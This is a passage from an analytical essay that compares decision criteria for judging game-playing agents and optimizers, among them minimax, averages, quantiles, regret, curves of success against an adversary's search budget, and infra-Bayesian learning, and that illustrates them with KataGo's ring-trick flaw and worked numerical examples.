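Leonard Savage criticized the minimax rule's pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book. In games, the rule excludes strong players with one rare flaw. If an optimizer must achieve the value of the game against every opponent, neither KataGo nor any professional it beats qualifies. The rule also doesn't reward exploiting weak opponents. In rock–paper–scissors, the minimax policy only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

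*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an extreme case of too broad a class, in which nature can choose any environment, including one where every reward is zero. Maximin can also make evidence worthless. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies choices between treatments when even unlimited data would not show which is better, and proves that in a general class of such problems, ignoring all the data is an optimal maximin strategy.

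A defender of the worst-case criterion can reply that games restrict an adversary far more than this. For example, a Go opponent can place a stone but can't make every game worthless. A defender can also break ties between policies with the best worst-case score by choosing the one with the best average. This helps in a Nim position that is lost against a perfect opponent, but not in rock–paper–scissors, where only one policy has the best worst-case score. It also doesn't help a strong player with a rare flaw.

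### Average case

An average-case criterion matches how people already judge players. A tournament record is an average over the opponents a player met, and people use ratings based on such records to predict results. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points in 11 games.

Legg and Hutter extend the idea to environments of every kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and define it formally as

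Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher.

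The environments in universal intelligence include opponents, even the best response to any computable policy. But the weights do not depend on the agent's policy, and an opponent that exploits one agent's flaw may take a long program to describe. If that program is 1,000 bits longer than an ordinary opponent's, the exploiting opponent gets 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight. A rare flaw may therefore hardly affect an agent's universal intelligence, even if a real adversary could find it easily.

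Legg and Hutter accept that intelligent behavior can lead into a rare trap. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering "Yes". "Yes" is the obvious answer by the 13th round, when the questioner shoots a player who gives it. Legg and Hutter hold that "Yes" is still the most intelligent answer, given what the player knows, and that a player who survives by answering "No" is just lucky. Worst-case reasoning would not help the player, since the questioner might just as well shoot someone for answering "No".

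In a game, however, opponents set traps on purpose and reuse the ones that work. An agent's average performance against past opponents stops being an accurate estimate of its future performance once new opponents learn its policy.

Averages can account for some of this. Legg and Hutter's environments can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so they include opponents that learn during a match, as many of the rock–paper–scissors bots do. Opponents who study the agent beforehand are harder to include, because the population of opponents then depends on the agent's policy. To calculate the average, an assessor has to predict which attacks each policy will attract, which takes much of the same work as a worst-case analysis.

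Dominitz and Manski also object to Legg and Hutter's weights. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones.

### Quantile

A quantile criterion can accept KataGo despite the ring trick if few opponents use the trick. It also needs only a threshold for an acceptable result, not a full payoff scale. Suppose one chess player beats half of all opponents and loses to the rest, while another draws with everyone. Their average scores are equal if a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, but the first player's average is higher if a win is worth 3 points and a draw 1, as in some tournaments. If the criterion is to win or draw against at least 90% of opponents, only the second player passes under either scoring system.

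An adversary concentrates on the cases that a quantile criterion leaves out. A policy that always loses to one in 200 opponent strategies still passes with α at 1%. An adversary with a copy of the policy has a 95% chance of finding a winning strategy within about 600 random tests, and can then win every game by playing it.

An assessor can choose α according to how hard opponents are likely to search. To keep an adversary's chance of success below 5% when it can test 1,000 random strategies, the policy must lose to fewer than about 1 in 20,000 strategies. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 tests without a loss, 60 times as many as the adversary runs. Even then, the 5% limit doesn't hold if the adversary uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

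### Regret

Savage proposed judging an option by its regret instead of its lowest payoff. In a game, a policy's regret against an opponent is the difference between its result and the best result any policy could achieve against that opponent. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose an agent may meet a master or a beginner and has two policies, with these chances of winning:

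| Policy | Against the master | Against the beginner | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 55% | 10% | 40 points |
| Aggressive | 5% | 95% | 5% | 5 points |

Maximin favors the cautious policy because it scores five points more against the master. Minimax regret favors the aggressive policy because the cautious one gives up 40 points against the beginner. Regret therefore gives credit for exploiting weak opponents and doesn't penalize an agent for losing to someone it could never have beaten.

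In rock–paper–scissors, ranking policies by their largest regret gives the same order as ranking them by their worst-case payoff. Against any opponent who always plays the same move, some reply wins every round, so a policy's largest regret is 1 minus its worst-case payoff.

A more serious problem is that regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the agent could also try a gambit that wins 60% of games against the master and none against the beginner. The gambit's largest regret is 95 points, so the rule would never select it. But it raises the best result against the master to 60%, which makes the largest regret 50 points for the cautious policy and 55 for the aggressive one. The rule now selects the cautious policy, although neither policy's win rates have changed.

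An assessor can avoid such reversals by always comparing a policy with every policy that the rules allow, but this can make the standard impossible to meet. For example, an opponent might play perfectly but resign after one secret sequence of moves. The best policy against this opponent wins every game, so any agent that can't guess the sequence has a large regret. If the class contains one such opponent for each of very many sequences, every policy has nearly the highest possible regret.

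Minimizing the largest regret may also fail to single out one choice. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many decision rules achieve the minimum, and all of them sometimes choose at random.

### Success against the adversary's budget

Instead of giving a single verdict, an assessor can plot how often a policy succeeds as the adversary's budget grows. Suppose a strong player wins 95% of its games against almost every opponent strategy, but one strategy in a million beats it every time. A mediocre player wins 40% of its games whatever the opponent does. An adversary tests k random strategies on a copy of the player, then uses the most effective one. The strong player's chance of winning is then

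0.95 × (1 − 0.000001)ᵏ.

| Strategies tested | Strong player with a rare flaw | Mediocre player without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 40% |
| 865,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 million | 5% | 40% |

The curves cross at about 865,000 tests. Each curve starts at the player's average on the left and approaches its worst case on the right. Reporting only the average or only the worst case leaves out the crossing point, which someone choosing between these players needs to know.

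The crossing point depends on how the adversary searches. The guided search that made simulated humanoids fall was more than 3,000 times as fast as random testing. If guidance helped as much here, the curves would cross at about 260 tests. The curves can also shift once an attack is known, because opponents can then copy it without searching, as an expert did with the ring trick. Each curve therefore has to come with a description of what the adversary knows and how it searches. A curve based on real attacks shows only an upper limit on the player's success.

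Choosing between the players still requires an estimate of the budgets that opponents will have. If a share q of opponents can search without limit and the rest test only one strategy, the two players do equally well on average when

0.95 × (1 − q) = 0.4,

which makes q about 58%. Below that share, the strong player wins more often despite its flaw.

### Learning which environment it is in

In her review of Flint's essay, Kosoy argued that an agent can steer a whole class of environments toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in, so it has to learn. If a definition leaves out learning, the study of "optimization risks" has to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions than AI risks do.

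Learning about an opponent is especially hard if the opponent is learning too. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it, in which case a player who uses that strategy violates the other player's assumption. An agent that averages over a list of fully described opponents may therefore leave out the one it faces.

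Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, proposed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a definite probability to every event, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that describes the environment only in part. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares this to imagining that an adversary selects a distribution from the set.

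For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a rock–paper–scissors opponent never plays rock, with no assumption about how often it plays paper or scissors. An agent that plays rock a third of the time and scissors the rest wins an average of 1/3 of a point per round whichever of the two the opponent plays, and no policy can guarantee a higher average. The agent gains from the opponent's weakness without predicting its moves.

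The agent doesn't know at first which hypothesis is true. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats the learning problem as a repeated zero-sum game and measures regret from the value of that game. Kosoy and Pathak write the regret after T rounds as

T × V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the most that an agent could guarantee per round if it knew the true hypothesis. In the example, V* is 1/3, even if the opponent always plays paper and the best reply would win every round. This makes V* easier to reach than the standard Savage proposed.

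For one class of problems with linear rewards and constraints, they give an efficient learning method whose regret grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They also show that several slightly broader classes are NP-hard, so an efficient general method for them probably does not exist.

This use of the worst case is less pessimistic than it sounds, because an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what its hypothesis leaves open. If anything could happen, a person planning the day would have to assume an immediate fatal stroke, but a hypothesis can limit the chance of one. Kosoy and Pathak note that their setting also includes adversaries with partial freedom, which can raise probabilities above a reference distribution only by a limited factor, like the adversary behind the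 tail average.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type for simple repeated choices. In one test, it chose between two options whose chances of paying out could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always picked the second, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance, and would not have switched even if the first had kept paying more. This makes sense if an adversary is trying to lure the agent, but if the chances stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent's chance of a payout each round is 0.3 lower than if it had picked the first option.

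Another test measured how much reward the agent gave up through this caution. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, the 70% option also sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that started with different beliefs about how common risky worlds were.

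| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Believed share of risky worlds | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none assumed | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none assumed | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual world. In a safe world, each choice of the worse option adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such choices. The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right beliefs and far better than one with the wrong beliefs, but it missed nearly all the available gain in safe worlds. A game player that treats every weak opponent as a possible trap similarly misses gains against opponents that really are weak.

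### Whether behavior would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The definition does not refer to success under perturbation. In the paper's main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time. If the probability changes to 0.1 and the mouse keeps choosing right, it finds the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that knows about the change and chooses left instead gets back to 70%, and this adaptation makes it an agent.

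A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A heavy enough rock could still pass any test of whether it keeps the pipe blocked, because no push within a given class would dislodge it. Flint's definition excludes the rock because it never moves toward the blocking position from elsewhere. But the definition would admit a ball that rolls into the same position, even though the ball would not adapt either. Kenton and colleagues also note that Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

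On their account, a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended, because it no longer adapts to changes in what its actions do. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. A frozen KataGo network could not have adapted to the original ring attack, but the larger system of the network, its training process and its developers did adapt. A program that searches ahead using the current rules is a borderline case, because it may change its moves when the rules change, even with a frozen network.

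This account does not require a choice between random and worst-case perturbations, because it tests whether a system responds to changed consequences, not whether it survives perturbations. But it does not measure performance, so a beginner who loses most games still counts as an agent if they would play differently under different rules.

### One criterion for three questions

People use these criteria to decide whether a system is an optimizer, how strong it is and whether they can rely on it. A single score per player can't rank the two players from the budget example by both strength and reliability, because the two rankings differ. The strong player should rank higher for strength, since it wins 95% of its games against ordinary opponents and would beat the mediocre player 60% of the time. For someone who expects thorough adversaries, the mediocre player is more reliable, since it still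 wins 40% of its games against them, while the strong player wins almost none.

The same formula can rank agents in either order, depending on the set of opponents. The lowest expected score over a set measures strength if the set contains only the ordinary mix of opponents, and reliability if it contains every policy that an opponent might find and use. The two sets may be almost the same for a program that plays only against hobbyists, but they are very different for a poker program that plays for money against strangers. As Dominitz and Manski point out, decision theory doesn't rank average, maximin or minimax-regret rules as more or less intelligent, so the choice among them has to depend on what the score is for.

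A high score alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every policy there has a perfect average, quantile and worst-case score, and no regret. A definition therefore also needs to compare the result with what would have happened if the player were absent or moved at random.

Even with such a comparison, the worst case is a poor way to decide whether a game player is an optimizer. If one opponent that always wins is enough to disqualify a player, the KataGo networks that lost to the ring trick were never optimizers, though nobody could have known this before someone found the trick. With an average or a quantile over current opponents, KataGo would stop being an optimizer once enough players had learned the trick, even if its program stayed the same. An average or a quantile over a fixed reference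 population avoids both results and still allows for rare failures. It is the best of these options for classifying a player, but it is little help in predicting how the player will do against someone who has studied it.
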